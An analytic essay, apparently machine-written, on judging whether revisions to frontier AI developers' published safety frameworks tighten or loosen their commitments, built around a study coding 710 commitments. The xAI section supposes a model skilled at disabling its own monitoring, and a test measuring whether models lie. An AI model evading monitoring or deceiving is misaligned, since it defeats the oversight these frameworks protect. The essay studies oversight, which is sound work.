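# Direction-ambiguous changes in frontier AI safety framework revisions

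## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the coding of changes

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers revise these documents, sometimes several times a year, and outside readers want to know whether a revision strengthens or weakens the developer's commitments. This is usually clear from the text, but some edits, called direction-ambiguous changes, can be read either way. Researchers who must give each edit a single label have to choose one reading, and their choices affect any claim that the frameworks as a group are getting weaker.

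The evaluation organisation METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Of these twelve policies, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve addressed updating the policy over time.

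### The form of a commitment

The core of a framework is a set of conditional promises. If a model meets a trigger, the developer must have a safeguard in place. The trigger is most often a capability threshold, but it can also be an increase in computing power or a date. When comparing versions, a commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may".

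One sentence from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) will serve as a specimen. "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold", OpenAI writes, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The sentence comes apart like this:

| Part | In OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the High threshold in one of the capability areas that OpenAI tracks |
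| Actor | OpenAI ("we") |
| Duty | Reduce the associated risks of severe harm until they are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Strength | Full: "do not deploy" is a flat statement of practice, with no "aim to" or "may" |
| Consequence | The model stays undeployed until OpenAI has met the duty |

Much of the commitment's meaning depends on terms defined elsewhere in the document. For biological and chemical risks, "High" means that the model gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI moved that baseline year or replaced "novices" with "experts", the commitment would require something different even though its own wording had not changed. Similarly, the meaning of "sufficiently minimized" depends on the document's safeguard standards. Anyone comparing two versions therefore has to check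 the definitions a commitment depends on as well as its wording.

OpenAI also has a Critical threshold, above High, that requires safeguards while a model is still in development, whatever the plans for release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it does. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. Because the wording of a threshold determines when such duties begin, changing a few words in a definition can matter more than adding a chapter.

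### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

Seven developers have published more than one labelled version of their safety frameworks. The dates in the table come from the document list in *Silent Revision* (2026), in which Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compares successive versions of the frameworks. Anthropic (2026) gives the same dates for its own versions up to 3.3. The last column records the revision account, which is the developer's own statement of what it changed.

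| Developer and framework | Versions | Revision account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) | Itemised lists for 2.0 and 2.1, a blog post for 3.0, marked-up copies for the others |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) | Change log of twelve items |
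| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | Blog posts for 2.0 and 3.0, itemised list for 3.1 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) | Change log |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second edition (Feb 2026) | Change log of six items |
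| Naver, AI Safety Framework | First version (17 Jun 2024), 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) | Prose account |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework and its successor | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025 and 30 Jun 2026 | None found |

Version numbers are a rough guide to the size of a revision. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a single footnote, widening the set of insiders that one of its security standards does not have to protect against. Anthropic described version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite". A developer can also change the text without changing the number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same web address or version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname, but in March 2025 Meta cut words from the statement of what its framework covers, which excluded models that match the existing frontier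 without exceeding it.

Zhu's list of versions ends in July 2026, but developers continued to revise their frameworks after that. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that Google had raised its security level for three kinds of dangerous capability and added "tracked" tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This suggests that Google revised its framework again after version 3.1. Google DeepMind had introduced tracked levels in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). By October, Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had separate assessments for critical and tracked levels of CBRN capability.

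OpenAI announced on 18 August that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fits the systems it is building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run and described the framework that would codify them as work in progress. Anthropic plans a further policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

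### Legal duties on revision

Until 2026, a developer could revise its framework however it liked and explain as much as it chose. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days. The statute does not define this term, as Zhu points out.

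Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice take on a second set of duties. They must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither text requires the developer to list each changed commitment or state which way it moved, so an entry can look compliant and convey little. For example, Microsoft's change log of February 2026 includes the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a topic and a reason but no direction. Readers must compare the two versions to learn that Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve.

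The law may also apply to a different document from a company's main safety framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes itself as the company's framework for the purposes of the California act and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) explained in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. On that description, OpenAI could loosen one of those extra practices without altering the document the statute governs. Anthropic has a similar companion text, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Anthropic has since withdrawn the three earlier versions, so Zhu could read Anthropic's account of the changes but could not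 check it.

### Why researchers code direction

If developers need not state whether a change tightens or loosens a framework, someone else has to work it out. Most published assessments do not attempt this. They score a single version against a list of desirable features, so the score is out of date once the developer revises the text. An auditor who reads only the current version cannot see earlier loosening, because it has become part of the baseline. A marked-up copy helps by showing every edit, but it does not distinguish punctuation fixes from deleted safeguards.

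Developers' own summaries are an uncertain guide to how a framework has changed. Google DeepMind put "Strengthening" in the title of its post on version 3.0, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. An outside review of the same OpenAI revision, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearly better organised and much better on misaligned models inside the company. But it found the passages on safeguards so vague about the level of assurance that the document was not "much of a commitment". Both judgments can be right about different passages, which is a good reason to label each commitment separately before judging the whole revision.

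The direction of a change records whether it loosens or tightens a requirement, regardless of whether the change was sensible. For example, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, concluded that the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months in version 2.0 so that its staff would not have to rush. This change is coded as a loosening because it requires less frequent testing, though it may have been sensible. The number of loosenings therefore does not measure how many changes were mistakes.

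### The design of Zhu's study

Zhu's study is the main systematic attempt at this labelling so far. Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, including the files that developers replaced without a new version number, along with nine companion documents and every revision account. Seven developers have at least two labelled versions, which gives nineteen version pairs (two consecutive versions of the same framework). Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full. Of the seven omitted pairs, five are Anthropic revisions with a marked-up copy, and the other two are Anthropic's revision from 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0.

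Zhu left out the pairs that came with a marked-up copy because the aim was to measure how much change goes unannounced, and a marked-up copy discloses every change. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it limits the evidence on the direction of changes because it removes most of Anthropic's smaller revisions. Zhu did trace one of these, from 3.0 to 3.1, as a separate check.

The unit of analysis is the commitment. A sentence counts as a commitment if the developer is its subject and it either contains a verb of commitment, from "must" to "may", or describes a standing practice in the present tense. Descriptions of the risk landscape, reports of past evaluations and statements about what other parties must do are excluded. Definitions of terms are formally excluded too, but the definition of a capability threshold counts as part of a trigger. Zhu sorts the commitments into nine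 categories. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer will evaluate, when, by what method, with which outsiders, what it will disclose and what a result obliges it to do. The other three are governance, security and mitigation.

For each pair, Zhu takes the commitments in the older text and looks for the passage in the newer one that covers the same object, even if it has been renumbered or reworded. Zhu then searches the newer text for commitments with no counterpart in the older one. This produces 710 commitment instances, with a promise that survives several revisions counted once in each pair. Each instance receives one of six outcome codes. In the table, the examples for "strengthened" and "added" come from Google DeepMind's own announcements, and the others are cases that Zhu describes.

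| Outcome code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The commitment survives with no material change | A developer renumbers its capability levels and keeps their force and scope |
| Strengthened | The commitment demands more | In 3.0 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Weakened | The commitment demands less | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" shrank to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation |
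| Removed | The commitment has no successor | In 3.0 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |
| Relocated | The commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations | Anthropic's security-audit commitments, now in its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Added | The commitment is new | Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels in 3.1 |

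The code "Relocated" covers commitments that leave a framework but still exist elsewhere. Deletions can have other innocent causes, such as a goal being met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal on automated red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, another companion document, because it had met the goal almost three months early. Someone comparing only the old and new roadmaps would see that the goal was gone but not why.

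A change is material, meaning that it alters what the commitment requires, if it affects any of six dimensions: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength of obligation, scope of disclosure, or consequence. Invented edits to OpenAI's sentence about High models illustrate all six. Extending the sentence to models OpenAI uses only in-house would change the scope. Redefining High to cover helping experts but no longer novices would move the trigger. Letting an outside body decide when the risks are low enough would add an actor, and writing "we aim not to deploy" would weaken the obligation. Promising to publish the test results would widen disclosure. Allowing release to vetted customers instead of prohibiting release would change the consequence.

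The coding ranks the strength of wording on a fixed scale, from strongest to weakest: (1) "must", "will", "commit to" and the plain present tense; (2) "intend", "aim" and "expect"; (3) "may", "could" and "consider"; and (4) "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the obligation, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list that begins with "for example" or "such as" only as illustration.

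Zhu considered and rejected other definitions of a material change. Counting every textual edit would bury changes of duty among changes of wording. Scoring both versions against an outside checklist would miss any commitment the checklist omits. Tracking only the verbs would miss changes of scope, actor and consequence, which make up most of the material changes in the corpus. The six dimensions are a defensible compromise for determining whether a commitment changed, but which way it moved depends on the coder's reading of each passage. Under Zhu's codebook, the written rules for assigning labels, the coder marks a commitment that moves both ways at once as "weakened" and attaches a flag. An AI model made the first pass through the 710 rows and Zhu reviewed the disputed ones, with no second human coder.

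The last step is to compare each material change with the developer's revision account and judge whether someone who read only the account would have learned of the change. The accounts did not identify 64 percent of material changes on a strict standard and 30 percent on a lenient one. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

When Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025, it made a second material edit whose direction is hard to code. The original text said Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards "a catastrophic outcome". The replacement changed that phrase to "a threat scenario", Meta's term for situations it has "identified as being potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome". In one such scenario, small groups of low-skilled people can reliably carry out complex laboratory work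 with biological agents. One coder could call the edit a tightening, because such a scenario falls short of a catastrophe. Evidence that a model helps with the laboratory work will arrive before evidence that it helps to cause mass death, so Meta would have to hold the model back sooner. Another coder could call it a loosening, because "a catastrophic outcome" in its ordinary sense covers disaster by any route, while the scenarios cover only the routes Meta has written down. A model that was dangerous in some other way would no longer trigger the rule. Both coders would agree that the edit is material, since it alters a trigger, but they would enter opposite codes for its direction.

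## A test for whether a change has one direction

Both coders of Meta's edit can be right, because each is thinking of a different AI model. Meta would have to hold back one model only under the new wording and the other only under the old wording. An edit has a single direction only if no such pair of cases exists.

### Comparing two versions situation by situation

We can treat each version of a commitment as a function that takes a situation and returns the actions the developer must take. A situation includes everything relevant to the duty, such as what the model can do, how long ago the last test was and whether a release is due. O(s) is what the old text requires in situation s, and N(s) is what the new text requires.

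One requirement demands at least as much as another, written N(s) ≥ O(s), if every course of action that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Testing every month demands at least as much as testing every three months, since nobody can do the former and fail the latter. It demands strictly more, written N(s) > O(s), if the reverse does not hold. A comparison of two versions then has four possible results:

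- The new version is tighter if N(s) ≥ O(s) in every situation and N(s) > O(s) in at least one.
- It is looser if O(s) ≥ N(s) in every situation and O(s) > N(s) in at least one.
- The two are equivalent if each demands at least as much as the other everywhere.
- Otherwise they are incomparable, and nobody can rank them without deciding how much each situation or action matters.

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. Whole numbers have a total order, because one of any two different numbers is always larger. Boxes ranked by whether one fits inside another have only a partial order, because with a long, flat box and a tall, narrow one, neither fits inside the other. In a partial order, two items can be unranked relative to each other without being equal.

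### Quarterly tests against tests before release

Suppose a developer replaces "test every three months" with "test before each release and every six months". A test before a release also counts towards the six-monthly requirement. The table shows the minimum testing each text requires of a developer that releases a model every month and of one that releases a single model a year.

| | Monthly releases, old text | Monthly releases, new text | One release a year, old text | One release a year, new text |
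|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tests in a year | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Longest gap between tests | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Releases that may go out without a fresh test | All 12 | None | The only one | None |

For the developer with monthly releases, the edit is a tightening, since any schedule that meets the new text also meets the old one. The two versions are incomparable even for the other developer alone. The new text halves this developer's number of tests, which a coder who only counted tests would call a loosening, but it also stops the developer from releasing its one model of the year based on a test nearly three months old, which the old text allowed.

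If every test is equally valuable, the break-even point is four evenly spaced releases a year. The spacing matters because a company that releases six models in the spring and none afterward could go half a year without a test. But tests may not be equally valuable. The developer with one release a year moves from four routine tests to one routine test and one just before release, so the new text is better if a test before release is worth more than three routine ones. Neither text specifies how many routine tests a test before release is worth.

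Naver made a similar exchange. Its 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating systems every quarter. Zhu treats the pre-launch impact assessments and post-launch evaluations in version 2.0 as replacing that goal, and codes the change as "weakened", without the flag for changes that go in both directions. That code may be correct, depending on how often Naver launches systems and how closely a pre-launch assessment resembles the old evaluation.

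In a partial order, two incomparable edits can also add up to a clear loosening. Suppose the developer in the invented example later replaces its text again, with "test every four months". This second edit is incomparable too, because it drops the tests before release but shortens the longest gap from six months to four. Between the first text and the third, however, the only change is that the interval has grown from three months to four. Someone who scored each incomparable edit as zero would get a total of zero and miss the loosening.

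### Precedents in software and law

Software engineers routinely make this comparison for access policies, the rules for who can read or change which files in a cloud service. Here the situation is a request, which the policy either allows or denies. One policy is at least as permissive as another if it allows every request the other allows. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that does this check by translating two policies into logical formulas and looking for a request that one allows and the other denies.

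In their example, the first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. The second policy allows every request that the first allows and many more, since strangers can read the whole folder, including the answers.

Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) describe the same four results of running the check in both directions in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*. They call policies "incomparable" when neither allows everything the other does. The check also finds changes in permissiveness that an author did not intend. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, engineers at a photo-sharing service split one long rule into three shorter ones for readability. The new rules look equivalent to the old one, but the rule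 that blocks access to private files also blocks their owners, so the policy has become less permissive.

Access policies only allow or deny access, but commitments in a safety framework have more parts. The nearest formal treatment of such rules comes from research on software agents. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines a norm by its condition, its obligation or prohibition, its deadline and its sanction, and compares norms by the sets of behaviour that violate them. For example, applying a road's 15 km/h speed limit only in heavy traffic relaxes it, as does raising it to 20 km/h or ending it halfway along the road. Where the road is too narrow for two cars to pass, changing which car must wait neither relaxes nor strengthens the rule, and the paper calls this an alteration.

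Their "alteration" category also includes revisions that are exactly as strict as the original. That would work poorly for safety frameworks, because it would give a renumbered clause the same label as an exchange of one duty for another.

People who compare rules written in ordinary prose often do not record the direction of every difference. *RegDivergence-101* (2026), a benchmark built from the requirements of the American and European medicines regulators, labels each pair of rules as agreeing, diverging or silent. It records a direction only where one regulator is silent. If the two regulators set different thresholds, the label does not show which is stricter.

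*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) suggests that prose easily produces incomparable rules. A software engineer described 47 access policies in loose everyday language, and GPT-4 wrote new policies from the descriptions. Most were incomparable to the originals, which the researchers attributed to imprecise descriptions. When the descriptions used a structured syntax, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases. GPT-4 is an old model and nobody was revising anything, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason to expect many incomparable commitments whenever a developer rewrites its framework from scratch.

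### Three sources of ambiguity

The test assumes that the coder knows both functions, O and N. A change can be direction-ambiguous even when the coder knows both, but often one of them is in doubt. Different evidence would help in each case.

In a **mixed change**, such as Meta's edit or the invented testing rule, both texts are clear but incomparable. Closer reading won't help, since the coder already knows what each text requires. Deciding the overall direction requires weighting the situations. If d measures how demanding a requirement is and w(s) is the weight of situation s, the new version is tighter overall when the sum of w(s) × [d(N(s)) − d(O(s))] over all situations is positive. Release calendars and incident records can inform the weights because they show which situations come up and what goes wrong in them, but how bad each outcome would be is partly a value judgment.

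Counting still involves a choice of weights, because it gives every case equal weight. Eiers and colleagues rank incomparable access policies by the total number of requests each allows. One AWS policy allows about 2.2 × 10²⁰⁵ requests, assuming names are at most 100 characters long. Removing the permission to read stored files lowers the total to about 1.8 × 10²⁰⁵, while removing a minor permission instead leaves the rounded total unchanged. These totals depend on how many names a file could have, which has little to do with how much harm a leak would do. A count of situations under a safety framework would also depend on how finely the coder had divided them.

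An **indeterminate change** introduces wording so vague that the change tightens the requirement on some reasonable readings and loosens it on others. Changing "test every three months" to "test regularly" is a tightening if "regularly" means monthly and a loosening if it means yearly. Vague wording does not always make a change indeterminate. "Every three months, or less often where staff consider that sufficient" is vague about how much less often, but it is looser than the original on any reading.

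A developer's later practice can settle some of these cases, but lenient practice is better evidence of what the words mean than strict practice is. A developer that goes on to test once a year and describes itself as compliant has shown that it reads "regularly" loosely. If it tests every month instead, it may be doing more than it thinks the text requires.

With a **contested baseline**, the doubt is about O. Suppose "test before deployment" becomes "test before external deployment". A reader who took "deployment" to include use by the company's own staff sees a loosening, while a reader who took it to mean release to customers sees no change. *Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) calls the sequence of words a provision and the meaning that interpretation gives them a norm. The test compares norms, which the coder has to infer from the provisions.

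Relevant evidence includes earlier drafts of the old text, what the developer said when it first published the commitment, and whether it tested models before its own staff used them. Statements from before the revision should count for more than later ones, because a developer accused of loosening a promise has an interest in claiming it never made it.

An edit can be ambiguous in more than one of these ways. If a coder is unsure both what the old trigger covered and how the developer will apply the new one, weights alone will not determine the edit's direction.

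### What a text permits and what a developer will do

So far the test has compared what the two texts permit. It could instead compare what a developer is expected to do under each text. When a revision adds discretion, the two comparisons can give opposite results.

One of Zhu's calibration examples concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A promise that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". In terms of what the text permits, this is a loosening, because the developer can still do everything it could do before and can now also choose not to update the safety case. The same reasoning applies to any edit that makes a duty optional.

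Now suppose the developer is conscientious and will update the safety case whenever there is good reason to. A commitment sets a minimum, so this developer was always free to do more, and discretion can improve its conduct only if the old duty was getting in the way. The duty might have used up staff time, as Anthropic concluded about its three-monthly evaluations. It might also have tied the company to an outdated method, or encouraged staff to stop once they had completed the required steps. These things do happen, but anyone who calls a discretionary clause a strengthening needs evidence that one of them happened at the developer in question.

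In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers they assessed qualify significant actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". They accept that this wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but note that it limits what outsiders can assess in advance.

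Comparing what the old and new texts permit is the better default for coding a revision, because it requires no assumption about the developer's character and because a promise matters most when the developer would rather not keep it. Someone estimating the actual danger from a company's models should instead ask how the company is likely to behave, which requires evidence from outside the framework.

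Text and internal practice can even move in opposite directions. A developer's framework might require a test every six months while its staff test every month. If the developer revises the framework to require a test every three months but cuts its actual testing to once every two months, it complies throughout. A coder working from the framework would correctly record a tightening, even though the developer now tests less often.

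A framework's text can also loosen without practice loosening, when a promise becomes more expensive to break. California's act allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' terms, a larger sanction does not change how strict a norm is but gives everyone a stronger reason to obey it. It also gives a developer a reason to promise less than it actually does. Its lawyers might cut a commitment to what they are sure the company can meet, while its engineers go on testing as before, or test more. Zhu draws on sociological work about "decoupling", in which organisations keep the formal structure they display separate from the work they do. A tighter text is therefore weak evidence of tighter practice, and practice may not have weakened when a text loosens.

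### Where the test runs out

Required actions may be impossible to rank even within a single situation. Suppose the old text requires an outside audit after a dangerous result, and the new text instead requires the developer to publish the result. Doing one does not satisfy the requirement to do the other, so the test correctly returns "incomparable". Ranking them would require deciding how much an audit is worth relative to publication.

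This problem has arisen in German employment law for decades, because an employer may depart from a collective agreement only in the employee's favour. Eurofound describes how Burda asked its employees, about 1,200 people, to accept worse conditions in exchange for job security, then argued that the exchange favoured them. Courts can reduce this problem by comparing terms only within subject groups. In *Tarifvertraglicher "Mitgliedervorteil"* (2025), the Federal Labour Court (BAG) treated working time and pay as one group and holiday as another. Rieger concludes in *Das Günstigkeitsprinzip als Grenze arbeitsrechtlicher Schutzgesetze* that clauses that remain ambivalent fall below the statutory minimum and are invalid. Zhu's rule of coding mixed changes as weakened works in much the same way. But a rule that protects employees by resolving doubts in their favour is not necessarily a good rule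 for measuring how often frameworks are weakened.

The other difficulty is that nobody can list every situation. Access policies avoid this problem because every request has the same form: someone wants to perform an action on a resource in a given context. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that in one policy language, the declared fields define every request that a comparison has to cover. A solver can then reason about all of these requests without listing them. Backes and colleagues report that users who tried to list every request soon found this intractable, while Zelkova answered 99 percent of real policy questions in under 160 milliseconds. No safety framework comes with a similar declaration of everything that can vary from one situation to another.

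Some edits can be classified without considering specific situations. Changing "every three months" to "every six months" is always a loosening, because any schedule that satisfies the first satisfies the second. For most changes of trigger or scope, though, the coder has to think of specific situations. Finding one where the new version is stricter and another where it is looser proves that the two versions are incomparable, but finding any number where it is stricter does not prove that it is never looser.

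A coder who spends longer looking for situations where a change has the opposite effect will tend to turn "strengthened" and "weakened" labels into "mixed". Two teams using the same codebook could then report different shares of mixed changes because one thought of more situations. Coders could limit this by fixing a list of realistic situations before they start. They could also record the two situations behind each "mixed" label, so that a reader could challenge the label by showing that one of them could not arise.

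## Numeric triggers replaced by qualitative judgment

Coders can compare two versions of a commitment situation by situation only if they know what each version requires. That is harder to know when a developer replaces a number with a phrase such as "substantially accelerating", because the developer now decides what meets the description. Zhu found that developers repeatedly replace numbers in triggers and thresholds this way. The four cases below are all coded "weakened", without the flag for changes that go in both directions. But the old numbers varied a lot in quality, and "weakened" fits some of these edits better than others.

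### Four triggers before and after

In the table, effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms and data, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as one trained with twice the computing power. MASK is a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

| Developer and versions | Old trigger | New trigger | What the revision account told readers |
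|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Google had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Deployment requires "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it identifies, with a margin of security | Nothing (no account) |
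| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | A goal of quarterly evaluation, brought forward if performance has "increased six times" | Impact assessment before launch and evaluation after it | Separate criteria for context, use case and impact replace a single performance criterion |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | A Risk Report every three to six months | The new calendar, but not the loss of the fourfold trigger |

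Developers' accounts of their revisions usually mention that triggers have changed but often don't explain how. Zhu found that, among trigger changes in revisions that came with an account, the account omitted the topic in 18 percent of cases, the lowest share for any category of commitment. In another 42 percent, including Google's "sharpened", it mentioned the topic without making the change clear.

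### Google DeepMind's research threshold

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up AI research so much that a stolen model could help a thief build more powerful models. Version 3.0 (2025) changed three things in the one-sentence definition of that threshold.

Only the loss of "can" has a clear direction, and it loosens the framework. A model that has sped up AI development evidently can do so, so every model that meets this part of the new definition also met the old one. But a model that could double the pace of research met only the old definition if nobody has yet used it for research. Zhu's note on the case mentions only the missing number, although the missing "can" is better evidence for the code "weakened".

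Removing the word also affects Google's new safety reviews of large internal deployments, which apply once a model has reached the threshold. Read literally, the new definition covers a model only after it has accelerated research, which it could hardly do without large-scale use inside a company. The review could therefore come after the deployment it is meant to assess. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it reaches the actual threshold, and may base them on signs that its own research is speeding up. Whether they prevent late reviews depends on how early Google sets them.

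The new baseline is unclear because "historical rates" could refer to different periods. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 4 points a year from 2012 to 2019, by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, and by 15 points in 2025. Suppose also that "substantially accelerating" still means doubling. The threshold under the old wording would be 20 points a year. It would fall to about 14, making it tighter, if "historical rates" means the average since 2012, but rise to 30 if it means the rate in the latest year.

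The remaining edit is the deletion of "e.g. 2x", which was the only indication of how much acceleration Google considered substantial. It is therefore reasonable to count the deletion as a change to Google's rule, although on a strict reading of Zhu's rule that examples only illustrate, it changes nothing. Google's rule could now be stricter or looser, since Google might treat a 50 percent speed-up as substantial or might wait for a tripling.

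The missing baseline became important in autumn 2026. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google's AI development was accelerating and that its models had begun helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called this a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Yet Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index was rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A rate can be steady over the past year and still be twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* named the years to compare with, but version 3.1 (2026) keeps the wording of 3.0, which does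 not, so Google can choose them.

Even when a revision keeps a numeric trigger, a smaller number does not always mean a lower threshold. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, gave the example of a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. The "2x" that followed applied to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on growth in computing power. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside review from October 2024, includes a calculation for a similar threshold at Anthropic. In that calculation, if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, everything else has to speed up 2.7 times before overall progress doubles. On those figures, Google's 3X and 2x set the threshold at about the same level.

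Google also removed a number when it moved from version 1.0 to 2.0, a pair of versions Zhu did not trace. Google had aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". This change is nearly identical to the invented example of replacing "test every three months" with "test regularly", and it is indeterminate for the same reason.

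### The other three triggers

xAI's old criterion was lax, since it allowed the company to deploy a model that lied in 49 percent of test cases. It was also narrow, because it measured only dishonesty, while the new criterion covers every systemic risk that xAI identifies. Taking this criterion alone, a model that lies in 55 percent of cases but that xAI considers acceptable fails only the old version. A model that lies in 30 percent of cases but is skilled at disabling its own monitoring, and that xAI considers unacceptable, fails only the new one. The change is therefore mixed.

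Still, "weakened" is easier to defend for xAI's change than for Google's missing number. Whether AI has substantially accelerated progress is a question of fact, which Google could get wrong and outsiders could dispute with evidence. xAI's new criterion depends on the company's own finding that a risk is acceptable, so it prevents deployment only of models that xAI has found too risky. The old criterion could also have prevented xAI from deploying a model it believed to be safe.

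Naver's change is ambiguous mostly because the old text does not say how to measure the sixfold increase in performance that served as the trigger. On a test scored out of 100, a model that starts above 17 could never meet the trigger. A model might meet it within months if the measure has no ceiling, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. A coder therefore cannot tell how much Naver gave up by dropping the trigger.

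Anthropic's change is the easiest to analyse because it replaced one number with another. Version 1.0 required an evaluation every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. Version 3.0 keeps only the six-month interval, so dropping the fourfold trigger matters when effective compute grows fourfold in less than six months.

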